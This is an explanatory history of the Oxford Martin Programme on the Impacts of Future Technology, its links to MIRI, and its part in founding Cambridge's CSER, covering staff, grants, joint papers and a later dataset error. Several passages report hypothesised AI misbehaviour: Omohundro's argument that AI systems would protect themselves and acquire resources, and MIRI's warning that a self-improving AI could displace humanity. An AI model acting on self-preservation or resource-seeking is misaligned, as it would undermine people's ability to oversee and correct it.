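# How the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology was linked to MIRI and to the founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

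## What were the Oxford programme, MIRI and CSER?

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (FutureTech) was a small research group at the University of Oxford. Its members studied where new technologies might lead over the next several decades, and one of their main subjects was machine superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom became its director in 2011, and it wound down in 2014 or 2015 (sources differ). The programme shared its director and offices with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older Oxford body. It also had close ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and to the people who were setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge.

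All these groups worked on existential risk. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes it as the ways in which humanity could go extinct prematurely or lose its long-term potential, so a civilisation that survived but could never recover would also count. Bostrom coined the term, but not everyone who adopted it kept this wider sense. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which MIRI's staff wrote under the organisation's former name, counts only the total destruction of the species and classes a disaster threatening 90% or even 99% of people as a "global catastrophic" risk. CSER's *About us* gives the centre's aim as reducing the risk of extinction or civilisational collapse. These differences mattered little for AI, because the outcome the groups feared most was human extinction, which every definition includes.

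### The programme and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a writer on computing, funded it through the interdisciplinary Oxford school now called the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years, and recalls that the staff sometimes had to take on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Around 2010 FHI shifted its emphasis to catastrophic risks and AI, and the new programme began soon afterwards.

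According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the programme aimed to predict the course and limits of transformative technologies thirty to fifty years ahead and to work out how society should prepare. Its researchers were to study some technologies in detail, such as machine superintelligence, and to cover human enhancement, synthetic biology and biosecurity, and surveillance more broadly. They would also do theoretical work on how to forecast technological change and steer it away from catastrophe. The School says the members' fields included moral philosophy, AI, decision theory, genomics, economics, nanotechnology, ecology and computational neuroscience.

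Outside Oxford, the programme became known for two pieces of work. In the first, Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over different occupations. Their paper is the source of the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls widely cited but also misunderstood. This research moved to a new Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment and continued after the original programme ended. The second was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestselling book on how machines might surpass people and what could go wrong if they did.

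The programme had its own funding, separate from FHI's. Sandberg puts the School's grant at £1.2m for 2012 to 2014, with a further £225,000 from a private donor. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the same two sums but dates the grant to 2011–2014 and the gift to 2011–2013. The grant's start dates may differ only because it was awarded before the money was spent, since Sandberg also places the award in 2011. Bostrom separately lists funding for FHI itself, including a £108,000 extension from the School for 2012 and a second private gift of £225,000 for 2012 to 2015.

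The programme and FHI were not fully separate, since Sandberg counts the programme's £1.2m grant as FHI's income. He also counts £1.3m from the School in earlier grants and extensions between 2006 and 2012, £0.9m from the reinsurance company Amlin, and £760,000 from private individuals before 2016. The programme's grant was nearly half of the School's support and a little over a quarter of all the income he adds up for those years.

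According to Bostrom's CV, the directorship ended in 2014, but according to the School's page, the grant ended in 2015. The staffing fits the School's date better, because the programme advertised a three-year research fellowship for which applications closed on 27 February 2012, and the full term could not have ended before 2015.

Four Oxford staff members were important in the dealings with MIRI and CSER. Bostrom directed both the programme and FHI. Stuart Armstrong arrived as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, as did Daniel Dewey in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had a doctorate in genomics, was the programme's academic project manager and later became CSER's first executive director.

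Ó hÉigeartaigh sent out the fellowship advert, *Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on Machine Superintelligence*. The new fellow would study the impacts, risks and foundations of machine intelligence, and would not develop particular AI applications. Candidates could come from computer science, mathematics, philosophy or other fields, and the salary ranged from £29,099 to £39,107. A companion advert, *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship*, offered a shorter post, one year full-time or two years part-time, on the socio-economic effects of technological change. The two posts covered the superintelligence and employment sides of the programme.

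FHI later peaked at about 40 staff. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its hiring and fundraising, and late in 2023 the Faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, an insider, blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but warns that the account is not unbiased. Bostrom now runs the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

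### Telling the programme from FHI

The 2012 fellowship advert lists the programme, the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI and the Oxford Martin School at the top, but does not show which was the employer. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed it for the programme from Suite 8, Littlegate House, the office building on St Ebbe's Street where FHI also worked. Applicants had to go to FHI's website for details, although the programme had its own.

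Later descriptions of the same people further blur the distinction between FutureTech and FHI. Sandberg calls Ó hÉigeartaigh "our very capable administrator", where "our" means FHI's. The biography on OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* page describes his Oxford job as running research programmes on emerging technologies and on catastrophic risk modelling "at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute", and does not mention FutureTech by name.

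The university's own publicity is no more consistent. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* misnames the programme as "the Institute's Future Impacts of Technology programme". The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) places FHI within both the School and the Faculty of Philosophy. A few months later, the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) called the School, which funded the programme, FHI's "parent organisation".

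The School lists *Superintelligence* among the programme's selected research. Sandberg traces it to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009, two years before the programme existed, and whose chapter on AI grew into a separate project. Both accounts can be right, because the programme supported the research while Bostrom finished the book but did not start it.

It is sensible to credit the programme only where a source names it or there is evidence that its money paid for the post. If a source names only FHI, the credit goes to FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's management and Frey's work on employment clearly meet this rule. Armstrong and Dewey are harder to classify, because Sandberg records their arrival without saying whose budget paid them. Dewey arrived in the year of the Tamas advert, which suggests a link, but Sandberg does not connect the two. This rule will sometimes give the programme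 too little credit, but crediting it with everything Bostrom's institute did between 2011 and 2015 would probably mislead readers more.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI is older than the English groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they hoped to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and by 2012 the institute's staff were warning that a self-improving AI might unintentionally displace human civilisation by using up things people need to live, such as carbon, oxygen and physical space. They proposed "Friendly AI", a system whose goals would stay safe for people however capable it became.

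For its first twelve years the institute mostly built a movement, through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the online forum Less Wrong. In December 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, announced that it would turn towards research. A separate organisation, Singularity University, had just acquired the Summit, and as part of the deal the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name to reduce confusion between the two. It became MIRI early in 2013, so earlier work appears under the old name. The research effort was still small. In November 2012 four people had spent a week in Berkeley working on a single problem in the mathematics of Friendly AI, partly to find out how large such a team should be. The winter appeal that followed sought up to $230,000, half of it in matching donations.

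MIRI still exists, but its priorities have changed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) puts public communication and policy change ahead of technical research, which the staff continued to support. They had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (how to make an advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a long period.

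MIRI explained at the time that Malo Bourgon was taking over the senior leadership role from Nate Soares, who was moving from executive director to president. Soares was still president in October 2026, when *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported his decision to stop saving for retirement. By mid-2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its staff were publishing a daily news service and campaigning for a global halt to frontier AI development, and a technical governance team had drafted a sample treaty to show how a halt could work. MIRI continued to issue policy memos through the autumn.

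### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER dates its beginning to 2012. Its three founders were Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They wanted to use a small part of the university's intellectual resources and reputation to help ensure that humanity has a long-term future. An international panel of advisers, including Stephen Hawking, added to the project's credibility. But it lacked research staff, and the first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015.

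CSER has a wider remit than MIRI. Its staff study biological and environmental risks as well as AI, and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres that study AI.

CSER is still active. Its previous director, Matthew Connelly, left for a post at Columbia University. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* advertised the vacancy for an initial year, to allow time to make the case for a permanent position. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist whose subjects include nuclear war, came from the University of Helsinki as director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. Amadae was still director in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* reported the launch of an open course on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's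 *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* advertised a post at the centre, starting by September 2026, that included teaching on a master's degree in the same subject.

### Main events, 2011 to 2015

- **January 2011:** FHI holds the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first devoted to AI.
- **2011:** The Oxford Martin School funds the programme, with Bostrom as director. Armstrong joins the Oxford staff.
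- **26 January 2012:** The scholarly society ISPR, in *Job* (2012), circulates the programme's advert for a fellow in machine superintelligence.
- **2012:** Dewey joins the Oxford staff. Price, Rees and Tallinn launch CSER.
- **December 2012:** Oxford hosts AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and FHI's companion meeting on its impacts. The Singularity Institute announces that it will change its name.
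- **Early 2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and the CV has the directorship of the programme ending. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that later funds AI safety research, starts work in the United States.
- **January 2015:** FLI holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico.
- **1 July 2015:** The University of Oxford announces a £1m grant from FLI to FHI and CSER.
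- **September 2015:** CSER's first postdoctoral researchers start work.
- **2015:** The School's grant to the programme ends.

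## What did the Oxford programme and MIRI do together?

Staff at Oxford and MIRI wrote papers together, visited each other and met at conferences. From 2013 MIRI also planned its research partly around what the Oxford group was already doing. A handful of people did most of the joint work, and their papers mostly carry FHI's name, even where an author also worked for the programme.

### People and meetings

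Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013), worked mainly on how advanced AI was likely to develop and what people could do beforehand to improve the outcome. In April 2011, when Stuart Armstrong was still at InhibOx and had not yet come to the university, he and Shulman released the abstract of a paper on AI arms races (Shulman and Armstrong, 2011). They argued that governments would have reason to hurry, because a lead of a few months might let one state disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, but that an accident could kill everyone. They also promised a simple mathematical model of such a race, a forerunner of the one they published with Bostrom in 2013.

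Early in 2012 Shulman spent two weeks in Oxford and, according to someone at the Singularity Institute, worked on strategy with FHI staff almost every day. The same person estimated that conversations among the two institutes' staff and a few outsiders came to thousands of hours, and said that almost none of the resulting work was in print.

Daniel Dewey moved from the Singularity Institute to the Oxford programme in 2012. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a running tally of the institute's publications, includes his 2011 paper "Learning What to Value" among the work of fellows and associates but not in the list for staff alone, so he was evidently a research associate rather than an employee. After his move, the institute still counted the paper he wrote for that December's conference as an associate's work. At Oxford he probably held the programme's fellowship in machine superintelligence,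 since its subject matched his own.

Oxford hosted two of the early meetings on the subject. At the first, FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, participants answered an informal poll on the emergence of machine intelligence, which Sandberg and Bostrom wrote up. The Singularity Institute's part is easier to trace at the second, AGI-12, in December 2012. It had offered $1,000 for the best paper on how to develop safe designs or goals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The institute reported that Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, won with "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", and it made him a research associate the same month. Shulman gave a talk on whether people could use untrustworthy emulations of human brains to make trustworthy ones.

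MIRI's contacts at Oxford led to a large share of its academic papers. Its research fellows published four peer-reviewed papers in 2012, two of them with an Oxford co-author. In 2013, MIRI's staff and associates had four papers aimed at journals, and Bostrom was an author of three, according to MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014). One of those three was about selecting embryos for intelligence and had little to do with AI.

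### The study of AI predictions

The best-documented joint project was a study of how well people predict the arrival of AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database that two Singularity Institute researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had built by searching the literature. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Kaj Sotala became a research fellow at the institute late in 2012.

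Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint. If the predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a collection of expert opinions he took the median expert's. He left the dates unchanged for predictions of a machine slightly below human level or far above it, because the two kinds were about equally common.

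The authors had reason to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any predicted dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback. The authors also distinguished "grind", which can be completed with enough effort and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous conjecture will be proved. Many forecasters expected AI once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its processing speed. They were assuming that AI needed only grind, often without arguing for it.

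The predicted dates varied widely and were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala used the predictions to test two popular theories. One, the "Maes-Garreau law", is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death.

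The evidence was stronger for the theory that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had clustered in much the same way. A date about twenty years off is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant to be proved wrong during the forecaster's current career. The paper concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and added nothing of value on timelines.

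Armstrong listed FHI as his affiliation on the paper. He and Sotala thanked the James Martin School, which funded the programme, and several individuals, including Bostrom, Dewey and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The programme may well have supported the study, but it was more clearly the work of FHI and the Singularity Institute.

### The dataset error

The comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. In May 2016, Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. It did have eight columns for how the predictor had reached a date, with headings such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority".

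The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition without further argument and lay people who relied on experts. It applied to 62 of the 95 predictions, leaving 33. These match the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts, so someone had evidently read a label for the method as a label for the person. An AI researcher who argued from a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala confirmed that the meaning of his coding had been misunderstood.

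Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, were on both sides of the comparison because they had made several predictions by different methods. These duplicates made up a little over a tenth of the data. Grace also found the AI researcher Marcus Hutter labelled a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach labelled an expert. She counted only about ten obviously dubious entries, so the labels reflected expertise to some extent, but not well enough to support a finding about experts.

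Armstrong supplied new figures for Grace's article. He sorted the predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so this difference does not mean that AGI researchers knew more. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages would fit groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. He still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though it looks slight among AI researchers outside AGI.

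Sotala maintains that the paper's broader conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines, survives because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research gave reason to expect bad forecasts. He is mostly right. The lifespan test never used the faulty column, and the cluster remains without it when the two groups are combined, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) falling 16 to 25 years ahead. But the study no longer gives any evidence that AI experts and lay people make the same predictions. A note now on the online copy of the Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter goes too far in attributing the paper's findings as a whole to a dataset error. Grace could find the mistake only because the paper's data had been published.

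### Five famous predictions

By 2016 the error had already spread to another paper. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh summarised the earlier results and repeated the claim that expert predictions did not differ from non-expert ones. They also added a statistic based on the same false division. When dates after 2100 were excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for non-expert ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the programme, so the paper is directly linked to it. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, Sotala contributed while he was a MIRI researcher.

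Most of the 2014 paper consists of five case studies, which do not depend on the error. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected significant progress on language, abstraction or machine self-improvement in one summer. They were the best-qualified people of their day, but they were badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, yet in 1965 he correctly predicted that the early successes would stall and that ambiguous language would cause trouble. He went too far when he suggested that digital computers were near their limit. The authors concluded from these two cases that even a careful reader at the time would have trusted the wrong side.

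They found predictions even in John Searle's "Chinese room", a 1980 thought experiment about a program that converses in Chinese without understanding it. Searle set no limit on what such a program could do, but his intuitions implied that the symbol-based AI of the time would fail. They judged this prediction correct.

Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements about the year 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, allowing two years' grace. They rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true, which the authors thought impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific. The authors were less impressed by Kurzweil's reviews of his own predictions, in one of which he gave himself 102 out of 108.

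The last case was Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that this could happen, but argued that Omohundro needed further assumptions to show that it was very likely, because plenty of intelligent humans do not behave that way. In general, they advised trusting explicit models over expert intuition and being less certain of both.

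### The race model

In October 2013 FHI published the arms-race model as a technical report, *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). The report lists no affiliations, but that April MIRI (2013) had named Shulman as a staff researcher who would spend nearly all of the year on strategy. MIRI later counted the report as its own work too.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where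 e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

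- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss. This gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and its safety depends on its lead. A large lead lets it be careful, but with a close rival it has to cut corners. For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

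| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect. The authors were surprised to find that the teams are always safest when they know nothing. But extra teams can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

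Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals build trust, share technology or merge. Secrecy about capabilities could also reduce the risk in some cases, but it would make trust harder to build. They acknowledged that real teams would have less precise information and differing levels of enmity towards one another. In the model, a disaster also harms everyone equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. The percentages therefore illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates of real danger.

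The report became a journal article in *AI & Society* in 2016, and researchers still cite it, for example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites it among works arguing that competitors in a race sacrifice some safety for speed. The article gives that claim little independent support, because the authors assumed the trade-off in their model and then worked out how bad the results could be if it holds.

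### How MIRI and Oxford divided the work

MIRI decided in December 2012 to concentrate on research but did not settle what kind. In its April 2013 strategy it chose the mathematics of Friendly AI, partly because it thought others could do the rest. FHI had increased its public outreach on AI and CSER was starting to do the same, and both had a university prestige that MIRI could not match.

MIRI still considered good strategic research valuable, but few people could do it, and it depended on assumptions that many academics did not share. Mathematicians could take an interest in a clearly stated problem whatever they thought of AI risk. MIRI cited the example of Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who commented on one of its draft results within hours of its going online.

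The division was never complete, as Shulman's work that year shows. In October 2013, Muehlhauser and two colleagues were still running small trials of outreach and strategy research, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. By the following June, MIRI planned to finish a few strategic projects and then leave most strategy research and most outreach to FHI and others, according to its *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). The outreach had succeeded well enough that AI researchers were asking what technical problems they could work on, and MIRI wanted to have an answer. These plans mention FHI but never the programme.

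Some of the unpublished strategy work reached the public through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The insider who described Shulman's visit wrote in early 2012 that much of what the two institutes had done over the previous five years was going into the book. MIRI's 2013 strategy supports this. In it, MIRI classed much of the book as "expository research", MIRI's term for writing up ideas previously available only in disorganised notes or in conversation with experts at places such as MIRI and FHI. MIRI also reported giving more than 100 hours of feedback on drafts during 2013.

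All of this comes from MIRI, and none of it identifies particular ideas in the book as MIRI's. In its 2013 strategy, MIRI also described the book as an example of FHI's own strategic research. MIRI's staff clearly read the drafts closely and often, but it is uncertain how much of the argument began with them. They planned to promote the book on publication and to write a reading guide. They also planned to hold back a list of research projects for students until the book was out, because the projects would then be much easier to describe.

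## What part did the Oxford programme play in founding CSER?

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012 with little help from Oxford. Oxford's main contribution came later, when the founders needed money and somebody to run the project. Bostrom joined them in a large grant application in January 2013. That August, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the Oxford programme, also became CSER's acting manager.

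### From a taxi to a press launch

Price and Tallinn met in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen during a conference. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that when he asked Tallinn what he worked on, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI. Tallinn also told him that he thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Price had heard such ideas before, but never from someone with a career in software who took them so seriously.

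Price was about to become a professor at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees. Rees had been warning about dangerous technologies, especially biotechnology, for years and had published a book on the subject, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and the three agreed to set up the centre when they met there.

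Price was less pessimistic than Tallinn but still thought there was cause for concern. He argued that people dominate their environment because of their intelligence, that biology limits it, and that machines need not have the same limits. He saw no good reason to be confident that people would survive if machines became much better at controlling the environment. Price used the term "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom, for catastrophic risks to the species from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had studied them more and they were probably less dangerous.

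Price dates CSER's start, at least online, to the launch of its website in June 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), had already mentioned the centre on the LessWrong forum in April, in a two-sentence notice titled *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University* (2012). He thought the people were good but expected the results to depend heavily on who ran the centre.

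The replies show that CSER had already made Bostrom's involvement public. One reader worried that if the same few people joined every organisation in the field, they might all overlook the same dangers. Muehlhauser disagreed and called Bostrom's involvement one of his main reasons for hope. Nobody in the discussion said what Bostrom was doing for CSER. He was probably an adviser, since later accounts name only Price, Rees and Tallinn as founders.

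The University of Cambridge publicised the project in November 2012 as a proposal for a new centre. Within two days, Google News listed 119 sources for the story. A LessWrong reader who checked sixteen of the articles found that eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films.

Ó hÉigeartaigh joined that discussion, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), and introduced himself as FHI's project manager. He was in touch with CSER but had no official role there. As he understood it, the centre did not yet exist "in a practical sense", because it had no employees and its founders were still gathering seed funding. FHI planned to support it and to collaborate where possible. Two months later, Price described the founding without mentioning Oxford.

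### The joint grant applications

After the launch, Price contacted FHI about applying together for academic grants to fund CSER's first research and joint work by the two groups. In August 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported on their progress in *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*.

In January they had sent their first application to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research across Europe. The application was for a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Bostrom as one of four lead investigators, alongside Price, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. By August the application had passed two rounds, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to recruit a full research team the following spring.

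The European Research Council turned down the application in the final round. *CSER Funding Update* reported that it had ranked highly. Ó hÉigeartaigh said it had always been a long shot, because the applicants wanted a lot of money for a subject that was not a traditional academic discipline. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in autumn 2013 also ranked highly but failed.

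The ERC project would have made CSER a large centre from the start. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, recorded that CSER would need around £5m for the work proposed in a recent large grant application, almost certainly the ERC one. The money would have paid for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator.

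FHI gave the founding of CSER the highest priority for three reasons. It expected the research to be valuable, thought a prominent centre at Cambridge would improve the whole field's reputation, and believed that academics as eminent as Rees and Price could influence policy and public opinion.

Price told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". By August 2013 its members included Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. CSER could attract famous supporters without much help from Oxford, but it had nobody to do the routine work.

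### A manager and seed funding

All three founders had other commitments. Rees and Price were already recruiting advisers, meeting funders and writing applications, and Tallinn was helping to design the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this was a poor use of their time. They could make connections that he could not, so he preferred to handle the general email, the university's bureaucracy and the slow work of writing grant applications himself.

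In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh announced that he would be CSER's acting manager for six to twelve months, under the founders' guidance. CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, had agreed to host CSER and help with logistics. Tallinn's seed funding paid for the time Ó hÉigeartaigh spent on CSER, which let FHI hire part-time staff to take over some of his work at Oxford.

Tallinn's initial gift was £60,000, according to Beckstead. It also paid for workshops, the founders' travel, the website and a little administrative help in Cambridge. By April 2014 CSER had received another £24,000, which allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to spend more time on it. Some of this may have come from two new sponsors, Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. CSER announced their support in the same update that reported the ERC's rejection, but didn't say how much they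 gave.

MIRI helped too, on a smaller scale. Muehlhauser gave Ó hÉigeartaigh advice and offered to have some of MIRI's volunteers work on tasks for CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked him in the August 2013 update on LessWrong, where many readers knew MIRI. In a nearly identical version for effective altruists, he thanked members of their movement for advice and support and did not mention MIRI.

It is uncertain whether any MIRI volunteers did work for CSER. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked effective altruists in Cambridge and the rest of Britain for volunteering for CSER.

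### The first money for researchers

In April 2014 CSER had a promise of £50,000 a year, expected to last three years, but still needed another £20,000 a year to employ even one postdoc. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one postdoc would be a poor test of the project. He wanted a full-time coordinator and at least two postdocs, and was preparing an application to a major foundation for £1.5m.

CSER worked mainly as a network in the meantime. In September 2014 it held a workshop on extreme technological risks with German policymakers. Early in 2015 it began monthly seminars with a debate on whether scientists should make bird flu more transmissible to study it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch estimated that each year of such work in a laboratory would cause at least 2,000 deaths on average, because an accident was unlikely but could kill more than a billion people. Derek Smith, who had worked on the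 original experiments, replied that the research was essential for judging how well to prepare for a natural pandemic.

By April 2015 CSER had enough money for three postdocs, but Hebden wrote that it was still not "really there" as a physical place. Ó hÉigeartaigh told her that people wrongly assumed the university would simply pay for a centre with famous founders.

That month CSER advertised for up to four researchers on a two-year project called "Towards a science of extreme technological risk". *Postdoctoral researcher*, the philosophy version of the advert, described a study with Dasgupta on cost-benefit analysis. The researcher would examine where the usual method fails for extreme risks, develop a better one, and use it to compare these risks with other global priorities. Two other studies covered ways to spot risks early and to encourage responsible innovation.

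Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists the project's budget as £0.8m, from several unnamed sources. Shahar Avin, one of CSER's first researchers, started in September 2015. CSER's first large grant with a clear funder began a month later. The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists an award of $2,744,668 for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, from October 2015 to September 2018, with Price as director. This is probably the £1.8m project of almost the same name on Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV, and it may have grown out of the foundation application he was preparing in 2014.

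The smaller project therefore probably paid for the first researchers, and the Templeton grant probably paid for much of the growth that followed. CSER grew from one researcher in September 2015 to eight in August 2016. Price led both projects, and neither the advert nor the foundation's summary mentions Bostrom or FHI. The applications that Oxford had formally joined failed, and the projects that eventually paid for staff were based in Cambridge. Oxford still had some part in the successful fundraising, because Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on it while on FHI's staff.

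### Ó hÉigeartaigh's move to Cambridge

Ó hÉigeartaigh moved gradually, and for almost two years he worked for both universities' centres:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Becomes academic project manager of the Oxford programme |
| August 2013 | Announces his role as acting manager of CSER |
| September 2013 | Becomes senior academic manager of FHI, while still managing the programme |
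| April 2014 | Stops managing the programme; begins moving from 30% to 80% of his time on CSER |
| October 2014 | Becomes CSER's executive director |
| April 2015 | Leaves FHI and joins Cambridge's staff |

Most of these dates come from his CV. The last is also consistent with *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge submission to Britain's national research assessment, which lists his employment at Cambridge as starting in April 2015. He therefore seems to have been on Oxford's staff for his first six months as CSER's executive director. The extra £24,000 in 2014 was meant to let him move to Cambridge and spend four days a week on CSER and one on FHI.

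His work at Oxford went beyond administration. He describes his position at FHI as that of a deputy director, and one of his main goals was to free Bostrom from management and meetings with funders. When he left, he passed his responsibilities to a director of research and a director of operations.

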